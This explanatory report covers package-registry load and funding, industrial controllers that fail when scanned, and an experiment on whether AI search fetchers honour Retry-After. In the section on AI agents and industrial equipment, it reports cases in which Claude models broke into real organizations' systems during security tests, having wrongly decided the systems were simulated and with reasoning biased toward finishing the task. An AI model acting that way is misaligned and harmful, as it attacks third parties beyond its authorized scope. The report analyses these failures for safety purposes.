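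Maven Central's download limits apply to the top few percent of traffic, and the thresholds will gradually fall, according to Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*. Blocks are short at first and can grow to 30 days if the overuse continues. Sonatype found that many organizations ignored the short blocks and investigated only when longer ones disrupted their work.

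Sometimes a company skips the cache without choosing to. Gradle often runs on temporary machines and checks more often for changes, and Sonatype says Gradle has no simple central setting that sends all of a company's builds through one cache. Sonatype has a stake in that dispute, but changing a default in one widely used tool could do more than persuading thousands of its users.

Sonatype's *I provide tooling that fetches Java components* asks toolmakers to reuse downloads, back off after failures, respect a customer's existing cache and send a User-Agent with a contact address. The advice also suits coding agents. If an agent starts every task on an empty machine, its maker can give all those machines a shared cache, which a user may be unable to do. An agent-specific User-Agent would also help registries count AI's share of downloads instead of guessing it.

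### Caching, paid plans and sponsorship

Caching is the cheapest remedy for repeated downloads, and small users may not need to run their own cache. ecosyste.ms' *Package registry proxy* offers a shared one that requires no account, although using it moves some of the bandwidth cost to another free service. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of a registry's other work, such as checking new packages for malware, which grows with the number of uploads.

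People who distribute packages from their own servers have fewer options. One author wrote on Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Join Linux Foundation Working Group to Address Machine-Generated Traffic* that automated build systems hammered his server until he made visitors answer a question before downloading. This stopped the builds, but anyone who wants automated access now has to download the package by hand and keep a copy.

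Paid plans could bring in regular income, but each way of charging has a weakness. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, summarizes a talk by its co-founder Michael Winser in *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters*. He warned that companies would avoid bandwidth charges by caching and copying packages. Caching would be a problem only for revenue, since registries want companies to cache packages. He also warned that companies would share subscription accounts, and that charging publishers could drive them to weaker alternatives. Something similar to the latter happened with Codename One, though its new repository isn't necessarily weaker.

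Open VSX is in a better position to charge than Maven Central because many of its users come through a few known editor makers. Maven Central's heaviest users are often unnamed customers of cloud providers. Charging the providers might be simpler, but it would discourage waste only if they passed the cost on to the customers responsible for the heavy use.

Sponsorship keeps access free, and most registries already depend on it. OpenSSF describes services that run on donated cloud credits, often with teams of just two or three people. Credits cover servers and bandwidth but not an engineer's salary, and donors don't have to increase them as traffic grows. Donors that are cloud providers are partly paying for load that their own customers create.

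On September 16, 2026, GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype were among the large companies that signed an OpenSSF pledge to go beyond donations, according to *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026). They said they intended to take part in new funding models as enterprise customers, but the pledge is not a contract. GitHub and Microsoft's support matters because they back npm and NuGet, neither of which had signed the 2025 letter.

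None of this would pay the volunteers who write the packages. Seldo (2026), in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, proposed that registries charge companies and automatically pass a share to maintainers. That would address the Kotlin developers' complaint about unpaid work but leave less of each fee for the servers and staff the registries are trying to fund.

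## Industrial controllers that fail when scanned

A program can halt a factory machine just by sending each device on the network a request to identify itself. The device that fails may be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that runs machinery such as pumps, valves and conveyors. Engineers call this kind of equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) found in offices. OT often stays in use for decades, so a scanner that is harmless in an office may reach devices whose makers never planned for scans.

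### The PLC's cycle

While it runs, a PLC repeats three steps:

1. It reads its inputs, such as the signal from a sensor that detects when a bottle is full.
2. It runs its program, called the logic, to work out what the machine should do next.
3. It writes its outputs, such as a signal that closes the filling valve.

One round of these steps is a cycle, which may take as little as a millisecond. If a bottle fills up just after the PLC has read the sensor, the PLC won't register the change until the next cycle, and it will close the valve only at the end of that cycle. Leaving aside delays in the sensor and the valve:

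**Longest reaction time = 2 × cycle time**

With a cycle of 5 milliseconds and a flow of 200 milliliters a second, the valve closes up to 10 milliseconds late and the bottle gets up to 2 milliliters too much. Engineers can allow for a small, steady delay. But if the cycle sometimes takes 50 milliseconds, the excess can reach 20 milliliters, and bottles from the same line will contain different amounts.

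### How network messages lengthen the cycle

A PLC also exchanges messages with operators' screens, other controllers and engineers' computers. In a simple design, one processor handles both the messages and the logic. If a cycle needs *W* milliseconds of processor time, and messages take up a share *u* of the processor's time, then:

**Cycle time = W / (1 − u)**

A broadcast message goes to every device on a network. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) that each device must spend time reading a broadcast even if the message doesn't concern it, and that too many can delay devices or lock them up.

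Suppose the PLC in the bottling plant needs 5 milliseconds for a cycle and 0.1 milliseconds to read a message. Fifty devices each send 20 broadcasts a second, so the PLC receives 1,000 messages a second and spends a tenth of its time reading them. If one device malfunctions and sends another 8,000 a second, the PLC has only a tenth of its time left to run its control logic.

| Messages per second | Share of processor time | Cycle time | Most excess liquid per bottle |
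|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 ms | 2 ml |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.6 ms | 2.2 ml |
| 5,000 | 50% | 10 ms | 4 ml |
| 9,000 | 90% | 50 ms | 20 ml |

The numbers are invented. Makers can reduce the effect by handling network messages on a separate processor or by limiting the share of processor time those messages can use. Many PLCs also have a watchdog, a timer that stops the program if a cycle takes too long. Stopping is usually safer than closing a valve at an unpredictable moment, but it also halts the machine.

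*You Snooze, You Lose* (Niedermaier, Malchow and colleagues, 2018) measured the cycle times of real programmable logic controllers (PLCs) under network attacks and found that well-known scanning tools also had measurable effects. A 2019 US government advisory warned that heavy network traffic could alter the cycle times of PLCs from ABB, Phoenix Contact, Schneider Electric, Siemens and WAGO, according to WaterISAC's *PLC Cycle Time Influences (Update A) (ICSA-19-106-03)* (2019). A measurable effect isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a few extra milliseconds make no difference to a PLC that fills a reservoir over several hours.

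### Why a single message can cause a fault

Heavy traffic can overload a device, but a single message can also make it fail if its software can't process that message. The network software in an old controller may be designed to handle only a few kinds of message from a few known devices. If its programmers left out a check for anything else, an unexpected message might overwrite part of the memory or leave the software waiting indefinitely.

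Scanners are good at finding such gaps because they send many kinds of message to identify a device. An office computer normally rejects the messages it can't use. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives three reasons why industrial devices do worse: their processors are typically generations behind, they often run on slow networks, and sloppy programming can go unnoticed for years because normal operation never exercises it.

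In *Risk-Based Safety Scoping of Adversary-Centric Security Testing on Operational Technology*, Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues describe two kinds of failure from their own tests on equipment from Siemens, Allen-Bradley and other makers. Some security tools produced so much traffic that messages arrived late or not at all. Others sent data that used up a device's resources or crashed it.

A few of the tools consistently caused a severe loss of availability, though most did not. The researchers note that newer product lines have more processing power, so they can tolerate more testing. A plant with recent equipment may therefore face a much smaller risk than the older incidents suggest, but many plants contain both old and new devices.

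### Scanning tools in the laboratory

The best evidence that ordinary scans can disable controllers comes from a laboratory at the University of Bristol. Samanis, Gardiner and Rashid (2022), in *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools*, compared 28 tools that list the devices on an industrial network. Some are passive and only listen to existing traffic, but most are active, sending messages and examining the replies. The test network had three Siemens devices, a Schneider Electric remote control unit and an Allen-Bradley PLC.

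Two scans caused devices to fail. In the first, a PLC's lights began to flash during a scan with Nmap, one of the most common scanning programs, and the device worked again only after the researchers switched its power off and on. In the second, a device stopped working when scanned with a technique that several of the tools use, and it also had to be switched off and on.

The researchers reported the first failure to the maker because a user with no special skills could cause it by accident. The maker couldn't reproduce the failure and replied that the product had reached the end of its life, but the device was still widely used and third parties were still selling it.

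This evidence is strong because the researchers scanned real equipment themselves and observed the results. But five devices are too few to establish a failure rate, and the paper doesn't identify which ones failed, so both failures may have occurred on the same device. The manufacturer tried and couldn't reproduce the first failure, which suggests that it depends on something particular, such as a software version.

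None of the tool documentation that Samanis and colleagues examined explained what might happen if someone used the tool on a live device, so a technician who read the manual first would have found no warning.

### Scans that disturbed working plants

Belden, which makes industrial networking equipment, has described a scan at a large car manufacturer that wanted a detailed list of every device on its network. The security company Tripwire scanned the network slowly and gently while the production line was down for scheduled maintenance. Even so, a variable frequency drive tripped. These drives control a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electric current.

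Everyone involved at first concluded that the scan couldn't, or at least shouldn't, have caused the failure. Investigators later found a hidden flaw in the drive that many kinds of disturbance could have triggered, including a flood of broadcasts or a series of malformed messages. The drive's maker confirmed the flaw in its own laboratory and fixed it.

Belden presents the episode as a success for scanning, and in some ways it was, because the scan exposed the flaw while nothing was running and other customers got a better drive. But the flaw and the scan together caused the drive to trip, since it had evidently been working until it was scanned. Belden was describing its own work and named neither the customer nor the drive, so outsiders can't check the details. The central fact is still fairly credible, because a company that sells scans has little reason to invent a case in which one tripped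 a drive.

Three older incidents are better known and have weaker documentation. In Duggan's account, all three began with people who had permission to test a network:

- Someone ran a ping sweep, which asks every address on a network whether a device is there, on a network that controlled robotic arms 9 feet long. One arm had been on standby. It became active and swung through 180 degrees, but the person in the room was out of its reach.
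- A ping sweep at a chip factory, meant to produce an inventory, froze a system that controlled production and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers.
- Consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into a part that connected directly to the control system. The system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), retells all three stories. It cites the 2005 Sandia report, so it adds authority but no independent evidence. Duggan gave no names, dates or technical analysis, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the ping sweep moved the arm. The stories are plausible given the Bristol results, but they don't show how often scans go wrong.

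Restarting a failed device can be dangerous in a plant. The NIST guide also describes a fire at NASA that began when staff applied a security patch to a component controlling a large engineering oven. The patch and the accompanying restart stopped the oven's control from running properly, and the resulting fire destroyed spacecraft hardware. The restart also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

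### The Browns Ferry shutdown

On August 19, 2006, both recirculation pumps, which drive water through the reactor core, stopped at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The reactor was running at 40 percent power, according to a letter from the NRC (2007) to members of Congress. A reactor of this type can become unstable at high power and low flow, so the operators followed their procedures and shut it down by hand, and the safety systems worked as designed.

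The pumps depended on variable frequency drives, whose controllers had stopped responding. Staff switched the control power off and on, reset the controllers and restarted the drives. A PLC for a water-purification system had failed at the same time, and it shared a network with the drives.

The plant's owner concluded that excessive network traffic had made the drive controllers fail. Staff then tested the controllers and confirmed that heavy traffic could disable them. The plant's 10-megabit-per-second network was fast enough to deliver that much traffic, and a modern network could deliver far more.

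Nobody established where the traffic came from. The Register (2007) reported that the PLC appeared to have flooded the network, but the NRC notice says the owner couldn't determine whether the PLC had caused the drives to fail or whether traffic from elsewhere had disabled both, and the vendor thought the PLC's failure was probably a symptom. In July 2007, in response to a question from members of Congress, the NRC said it had not conclusively found the source.

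The NRC ruled out a source outside the plant, partly because the controllers had no remote access. Control Global's *Network Design and Testing* (2007) suggested an overloaded network switch, a malfunctioning device or a scan by IT staff, but acknowledged that the notice had too little detail for a firm judgment. A scan is possible, but neither the notice nor the letter mentions one, so Browns Ferry shouldn't count as a scanner incident. Stouffer and colleagues class it as a "structural" event and the scanner incidents as accidental.

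The investigation and tests on the actual equipment are still good evidence that traffic alone can stop industrial devices, with no attacker involved. The repair also worked without anyone knowing who sent the messages. Before restarting Unit 3, the owner disconnected its drives from the network, and it did the same for Unit 2. It then developed and installed firewalls that limit which connections and how much traffic can reach the vulnerable devices.

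### The dispute over scanning live plants

In 2005, Duggan advised against sending test messages to any operational control system. A list of devices is useful, but people can get most of that information in other ways, and a mistake may ruin a batch, cut off a city's gas or injure someone. In its current guidance, NIST is a little less strict and recommends trying scanning tools offline first and running active scans during planned outages whenever possible.

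runZero's *Operational technology (OT)*, a blog post by Tod Beardsley, attacks this caution as an excuse for bad engineering. Processors and memory are cheap, and reliable network software has existed for decades. If a safety-critical controller collapses when it receives a malformed message, Beardsley argues, its maker has shipped a product with a serious bug. Telling customers not to scan it leaves the bug in place, and attackers won't wait for a planned outage before they send such messages.

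His criticism of the makers seems right. The Bristol failures involved common tools, and replying that the product has reached the end of its life doesn't help the plants still using it. But better design in future products doesn't protect a plant that has to keep a twenty-year-old controller running this year. The possibility that an attacker could crash a device is a good reason to look for the weakness when a crash would do little harm, but not to risk a crash during production.

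Beardsley has a better argument about scanners with a special mode for industrial equipment. One security vendor tells customers in its manual to use only that mode on such devices, because its ordinary scans may crash them. Customers must therefore already know exactly where their industrial devices are, although finding unknown devices is one of the main reasons to buy a scanner. The consultants at the gas utility had a similar problem when the office network turned out to lead to the control system. A rule against scanning OT gives little protection if nobody knows which parts of the network are OT.

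runZero's own answer is what Beardsley calls "exceedingly polite" scanning, with few messages and careful choices about what to send. The company sells network discovery and now belongs to Dragos, an industrial security firm, so it has a commercial interest in showing that this works. The post doesn't report how often its scans disturb devices. Staves and colleagues' finding that most tools caused no severe loss does suggest that careful scanning is often feasible. The tripped drive at the car factory shows why "often" may not be enough, because that scan was slow, gentle and well planned.

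Before scanning, a plant's owner needs evidence about the particular devices on the network. A controller that has passed repeated scans in a test setup is a reasonable candidate for a slow scan in production, but scanning carefully offers little assurance that an untested controller will keep working.

### Listening, spare devices and planned stops

Owners have much safer ways to learn about their devices than running an untested scan on an operating plant. Each method leaves gaps, so a plant will often need more than one.

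| Method | Main advantage | Risk to production | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive listening | Sends nothing to the devices | Low, if copying the traffic doesn't slow the network | Devices that send nothing while someone is listening |
| Testing on spare devices | Reveals faults before they can do damage | None, if the test network is separate | Faults that depend on the plant's own software versions or load |
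| Scanning during a planned stop | Reaches the plant's actual devices | Lower than in production, but machinery may still move | Devices that are off, and faults that appear only under load |

In passive listening, a network switch copies the messages that pass through it to a monitoring computer, which uses them to identify the devices on the network. Samanis and colleagues write that this poses no risk to the devices, but Stouffer and colleagues warn that copying traffic through a switch can affect the control system's performance.

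Byrne, Abukhousa and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks*, timed how long two electricity meters took to answer requests, with and without a monitoring system copying the traffic. Answers took about 6 milliseconds. With monitoring, the average was 0.01 milliseconds longer for one meter and 0.11 milliseconds longer for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. That is reassuring for similar systems, but the setup had a single switch and the comparison covered only an hour. The researchers didn't test the much faster messages that protect power lines, where a delay would matter more.

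The larger weakness of listening is what it misses. If a device sends messages at random moments, *r* times a month on average, the chance of detecting it within *t* months is:

**Chance of detection = 1 − e^(−rt)**

If a backup controller sends an average of one message a month at random times, passive listening has a 39 percent chance of detecting it within half a month and a 95 percent chance within three months. Real devices send messages less randomly, and listening might never detect a controller that stays silent until the main one fails. Listening also reveals only what the messages contain. In the Bristol tests, a passive tool gave detailed information about an older Siemens device but little about a newer one.

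Duggan suggested other ways to find devices without sending the controllers new messages, such as reading the tables of connected devices that network switches keep, or following the cables through the building. This takes more work than a scan but can find a silent device that listening would miss.

**Testing on spare devices.** A plant can keep a spare controller for each combination of model and software version it uses, and scan the spares on a separate network. If a spare crashes, someone can restart it without affecting the plant. A plant with 200 controllers but only 25 such combinations would need 25 spares to cover them all, though buying that many may be too expensive for a small water utility.

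If a spare controller survives a scan, that is good but incomplete evidence that the one in production will too. Staves and colleagues note that test setups are usually smaller than real plants, so they can't reproduce every interaction among large groups of devices. An idle spare also has processor time to handle the scan's messages, while the production controller may not. Testers should therefore run the real program on the spare and simulate normal traffic, at least for important machines.

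Scanning during a planned maintenance stop reaches the plant's real devices when a failure would do less harm. This helped Belden's customer, whose drive would have caused a much more serious problem if the line had been running. But a stopped line isn't necessarily safe for the people working on it. Duggan's robotic arm was on standby before it moved, and maintenance brings people closer to machinery than production does.

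Planned stops may also be rare, and a device that passes a scan during one may still fail if scanned under a full workload. Duggan recommended telling control-room staff about any test in advance and having people present who could operate the plant by hand. The advice applies equally during a stop, because somebody must be ready to restart a device and check that it returns to a safe state.

### AI agents and industrial equipment

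None of the works named above documents a controller fault that an AI agent caused by accident. This is little evidence of how safe agents are around such equipment, because many of the incidents happened long before agents existed, and plants can misidentify the cause of a fault. At the car factory, everyone initially ruled out the scan, and at Browns Ferry nobody ever found the source of the traffic.

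An agent asked to list every device on a company's network could cause the same faults, because it may choose the same tools that an IT technician would. But a technician at a factory may know which part of the network runs the machinery, while the agent has only the information in its instructions and the replies it receives.

In August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens PLCs and disguising them as monitoring tools. The agencies believe the attackers are gathering information and preparing to disrupt plants. This shows that AI makes it easier to attack controllers deliberately, but it isn't evidence that agents break them by accident.

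The warning will probably make accidents harder to recognize. The agencies advise plants to watch for a client that contacts network addresses one after another, but an agent compiling a harmless inventory might do the same. They also advise owners to start by listing all their Siemens PLCs. Any owner who gives that job to an agent should tell it which methods it may use.

Agents can also be wrong about which network they are on. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organizations' systems during security tests. The model's task in these tests was to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to enter.

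Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In its written reasoning, it recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was genuine and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realized the mistake, but in most of Anthropic's later reruns it continued.

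Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it wasn't. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model individual pieces of the same evidence without the preceding events, they were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning during the test had been biased toward continuing the task. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, with the models attacking real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now considers that explanation too generous to the models.

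The summaries of the four incidents mention no industrial equipment, and the models were carrying out intrusions because the exercise required it, whereas an agent doing ordinary maintenance would have no such instruction. The incidents are relevant to controllers because an agent might make the same kind of mistake about a factory network, for example by treating a live controller as a spare on a test bench.

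Clearer instructions would help with some of these mistakes. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

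A plant can protect its controllers with a firewall between them and any network on which an agent works. The firewall can block a scan even if the agent has misidentified the network it is on, and it also stops scans from technicians who make the same mistake.

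## An experiment on whether AI search agents wait when a server asks

An overloaded web server can send a client a short reply asking it to come back later, rather than shutting it out completely as a firewall does. This helps only if the client is programmed to wait. In autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues, a team mostly at the Saudi university KAUST, tested whether the programs that fetch pages for AI search do wait. They set up web pages with a dozen kinds of fault and unusual reply, then counted the requests that arrived.

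### Status codes and Retry-After

Every reply from a web server carries a three-digit status code. The code 200 means the request succeeded. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard for web requests, defines most of the codes that matter during an overload. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the code 429.

| Code | Meaning | Sensible response by a client |
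|---|---|---|
| 429 Too Many Requests | This client has exceeded a rate limit | Wait, then send requests more slowly |
| 503 Service Unavailable | The server is overloaded or under maintenance for a while | Wait, then retry |
| 500 Internal Server Error | Something unexpected went wrong on the server | Retry a few times at most, with pauses |
| 403 Forbidden | The server refuses the request | Don't repeat it automatically |
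| 404 Not Found | The server has no such page at the moment | Don't repeat it automatically |

Chen and colleagues treat 403 and 404 as permanent errors. Under the standard, however, a 404 doesn't indicate whether the page's absence is permanent. If the page is known to be gone for good, the server should send 410 ("gone"). Servers also use 403 for temporary problems, as GitHub did to stop the credential loop in August. A client can therefore reasonably try such a page again a week later, but repeating the request within a second is almost always a waste.

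A server can include a Retry-After header with a 429 or 503, a line that gives either a number of seconds to wait or a date to wait until. "Retry-After: 120" means the client should wait two minutes. Under the standard, a client only "ought to wait", so ignoring the header breaks no binding rule.

The server doesn't have to send any of this. Nottingham and Fielding note that even a refusal takes some work, so a server under heavy load may do better to drop connections without replying. A client whose connection is dropped receives no instructions, so it also needs its own rule for waiting.

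### Two servers and pages with hidden codes

Chen and colleagues ran two web servers with the same content. One was behind Cloudflare's network, with caching switched off so that every request reached the researchers' machine. The other was connected directly to the internet, which let them check whether Cloudflare was affecting the results. The findings from the two servers agreed, except for two faults that Cloudflare reported to the fetchers differently.

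In each test, the researchers gave an AI service a web address and asked it to quote a code from the page. The codes were impossible to guess, so a correct answer showed that the service had read the page. The address also contained a tag for the service being tested, which let the researchers match each request in their log to a service even if the fetcher used a false name.

The study covered the search APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The researchers also typed questions by hand into ten consumer apps: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat, Qwen, Meta AI, Perplexity and Copilot. They started their runs between September 15 and November 10, 2026.

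However, the failure tests covered only three of these services, the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so the paper's claim that "no service acts on Retry-After" is based on only those three. The researchers left out Google's tool because it sometimes reported an error for a page it had just downloaded in full. They used the apps instead to study whether services reuse pages and check robots.txt, a file of rules for automated clients.

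The faults were all on the researchers' own servers, so no other site had to handle the resulting retries. They used other people's sites only to read public pages, at most once every five minutes, and to ask the AI services about those pages. They chose sites whose robots.txt files allowed this. They recorded the fetchers' addresses to count them and find out which networks owned them, but not to identify individuals. Their university's review board confirmed that the study involved no human data.

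### Requests after each failure

The three fetchers behaved very differently. The table gives the number of requests that reached the server for one question:

| Server's response | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 503 with a ten-second Retry-After | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 429 with a Retry-After in seconds | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 403 or 404 | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Connection dropped | 3–5 | 1–3 | 6–8 |
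| Two failures, then the page | 3 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Endless redirect | 2 | 10 | 57–77 |

The paper's main text and appendix give conflicting figures for some of these ranges. For OpenAI after a 500, the main text gives 3 to 8 requests and the appendix gives 3 to 4. For xAI after a 403 or 404, the main text gives 4 to 14 and the appendix gives 4 to 7. The researchers don't explain the differences, but the services compare the same way with either set of figures.

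OpenAI's agent retried after server errors and dropped connections but not after a 403 or 404, which is roughly what the standard suggests. Retrying also helped its users, because a third request could retrieve a page that had failed twice. Anthropic's agent usually gave up after one failure. This puts the least load on the server, but a brief fault can then keep a working page out of the answer.

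xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The requests overlapped in time, so they can't all have been retries. For a site, this multiplies the cost of every question. If a page is 2 megabytes, six requests download 12 megabytes, although xAI's model used only the first half megabyte of long pages in the tests.

A site would find it hard to limit xAI's requests. The 8,286 requests came from 7,774 addresses in about 1,260 networks and were labeled as coming from ordinary browsers on a Mac. Nearly every request came from a new address, so a rate limit on each address would almost never take effect. In a random sample of 100 requests, 62 came from internet or phone companies and 38 from hosting companies. Those 62 resemble the requests that crawlers sent to UNC's library from home addresses, but many phone companies also rent out servers,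 so the sample doesn't prove that xAI's requests passed through people's homes.

The endless redirect tested whether each company's fetcher would eventually stop. A redirect tells a client to request a different address, and a misconfigured site can send clients in circles. OpenAI's fetcher followed one redirect and stopped, Anthropic's followed nine, and xAI's made 57 to 77 requests. xAI's large total could come from parallel fetches rather than a missing limit. If five to seven fetches ran at once, each would have stopped after about ten requests, much as Anthropic's did.

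### Why none of the three waited

The researchers sent a ten-second Retry-After header with both a 503 and a 429 response, and none of the fetchers waited ten seconds before trying again. But only one result clearly shows a fetcher adding load by ignoring the header. After the 503, OpenAI's fetcher tried again before the ten seconds had passed.

After the 429, OpenAI sent no further request, and Anthropic sent none after either code. Giving up puts even less load on an overloaded server than returning in ten seconds. xAI's fetcher may have sent much of its batch before the first reply arrived, in which case the Retry-After header would have come too late to affect those requests. xAI could reduce the load more by sending one request instead of six than by obeying the header.

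The researchers confirmed with an ordinary download program that the header got through Cloudflare, but they couldn't see what each fetcher received. It is also understandable for a fetcher not to wait, because a user is usually waiting for the answer. Giving up and telling the user that the site is busy would comply with the server's request without making the user wait. The user may still pay for the attempt, however, because a failed fetch used about as many tokens, the units of text that the APIs charge for, as a successful one.

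### How shared copies reduce the load

AI services also save sites some work. When the researchers asked about a page from one account and then from another, the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered the later question from a stored copy, without contacting the site again. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the same page at different times of one day. Using the lifetimes that the researchers measured, the site would receive approximately:

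| API | How long it kept a copy | Requests to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than three days | 1 |
| xAI | About a day | 6 |
| OpenAI | About 30 minutes | At most 48 |
| Google | No reuse in a small test | 1,000 |

Repeated questions didn't make OpenAI or xAI keep a stored copy of a page for longer, so they eventually fetch even a very popular page again. Among the apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared pages between users in every run, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again each time.

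The savings disappear if the 1,000 people ask about 1,000 different pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers would then send about 1,000 requests and xAI's about 6,000. Sharing therefore helps a news site with one popular story far more than a library catalog with a billion possible search pages. The three APIs treated addresses that differed only in the order of their search terms as the same page, which would remove some of a catalog's duplicates, but they treated an address with an added filter as a new page. Chen and colleagues couldn't measure how often real users' questions overlap, which only the vendors know.

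Some of the savings come from ignoring sites' caching instructions. A site can send a Cache-Control header to set how long others may reuse a page, or "no-store" to tell them not to keep a copy. OpenAI and xAI reused pages regardless. Anthropic did the same until mid-October, when it began to fetch the researchers' no-store pages again for every question, which gave users more current answers but sent the site more requests. None of the three asked the server whether a page had changed since the last fetch, which would have let it send a very short reply instead of resending an unchanged page.

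The services also held off requesting a page again after it returned an error. OpenAI waited about 25 minutes, and Anthropic didn't request the page again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. xAI held off only after a 404. These pauses are far longer than the ten seconds in the Retry-After test, so they take more load off a failing page than obeying the header would have. But they continue after the site has recovered, and the services still tell users that the page is broken.

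### Limits of the experiment

The results for each fault come from only six runs, three on each server. That is enough to show that Anthropic sends fewer requests than xAI, but not to find the most either might send. The failure tests used one model from each vendor: gpt-5-mini, claude-sonnet-5 and grok-4.3. The questions in these tests came from a server in Saudi Arabia, and both websites were new. A vendor may treat an established site, or a question from another country, differently.

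Vendors can also change their fetchers at any time, as Anthropic did during the study. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote most of the measurement software, but the researchers checked its output and released the code and data.

The tests probably understate how many requests an ordinary question causes, because each test question named one page to read. A service that has to find its own sources may open many pages. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti in which a single question could lead to 10 to 40 fetches.

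The servers in the experiment were also never overloaded and sent error codes on command, so the results don't show what happens when thousands of people ask AI search agents about a site that is already failing.

### Back-off with random delay

When a server gives no waiting time, a client can choose its own by exponential back-off, which doubles the wait after each failure up to a cap. But if many clients fail at the same moment and follow the same rule, they also return at the same moment. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), guidance from Amazon's cloud division, warns that such clients produce clusters of retries. The usual remedy is to pick the wait at random, as in the rule called "full jitter", which *Solving the Thundering Herd Problem* describes:

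**wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^attempt))**

Here, *attempt* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the next, and so on. With a base of 1 second and a cap of 60, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, then 60 seconds for every later retry. The client picks any time between zero and the limit for that retry.

Suppose 1,000 clients fail together when a server briefly goes down. The server comes back at once, but it can answer only 100 requests per second and refuses the rest. Without randomness, each client waits for the full limit. All 1,000 return after 1 second, and the server answers 100. The other 900 return together at 3 seconds, and 100 more succeed. The next rounds come at 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds, then once a minute. The last 100 clients get their answers after 303 seconds, although the server was busy for only ten of those seconds.

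With random waits, the retries soon spread out. The figures in the last column come from a rough calculation:

| Time since the failure | Clients answered, fixed waits | Clients answered, random waits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 200 | 500 |
| 10 seconds | 300 | About 870 |
| 20 seconds | 400 | Nearly all |
| 60 seconds | 500 | All |

The clients also make fewer retries, a little over 3,000 instead of 5,500. Randomness doesn't help in the first second, when all 1,000 clients still make their first retry. It helps later because the waits are longer and can spread the clients over more time.

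The same problem can arise when clients obey Retry-After exactly. If a server tells 1,000 clients to wait ten seconds, they all come back ten seconds later. A well-designed client treats the stated time as a minimum and adds a random delay. Programmers rarely need to write the back-off themselves. AWS noted in a 2023 update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* that most of its software development kits now support it.

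Back-off alone can't end a long overload while new requests keep arriving, as in the earlier example of a retry storm. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) points out that back-off does help when each client handles one task after another, because waiting also delays the client's next task. It doesn't help when a million people each visit a site once, because one person's wait doesn't affect when the next person arrives.

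AI search resembles those million visitors if every question leads to a separate fetch. But one company runs all the fetches for its service, so it could slow them down together, which the million visitors can't do. After a 503 or 429 response with a ten-second Retry-After, it could hold every request to that site for ten seconds, no matter which user had asked.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have part of what this requires, since both already keep a record across questions that a page has failed. When a site reports an overload, they would have to apply that record to the whole site and clear it when the stated wait ends, instead of minutes or hours later.

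### Netgear's routers and the Wisconsin time server

In 2003, clients that a company had shipped with no back-off flooded the University of Wisconsin–Madison's public time server, which other computers ask for the correct time. At about 8 a.m. on May 14, requests to the server pushed the university's incoming traffic far above its usual peak of around 40,000 packets a second. Staff assumed it was an attack, blocked the requests and expected them to stop within hours. A month later, more than 250,000 requests a second were arriving and the number was still rising, according to the university's *Flawed Routers Flood University of Wisconsin Internet Time Server* (2003).

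Dave Plonka, who investigated for the university, let a few of the requests through and found they were valid. He asked staff at two other universities to trace senders on their networks, and both found home routers made by Netgear. The university's address was built into the routers' software. A router requested the time once a second until it got an answer, then waited between a minute and a day before sending another request, depending on the model and software version.

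The block therefore helped keep the flood going, because a router that received no answer never slowed down. Netgear had made 707,147 of the devices. If 700,000 of them each sent one request a second, the university would receive 426 megabits a second. If the server answered them all and each router then waited one minute, the rate would fall below 12,000 requests a second. Exponential back-off would have helped even if the server never answered. With random waits capped at an hour, the average wait would eventually reach half an hour, and 700,000 routers would send about 390 requests a second.

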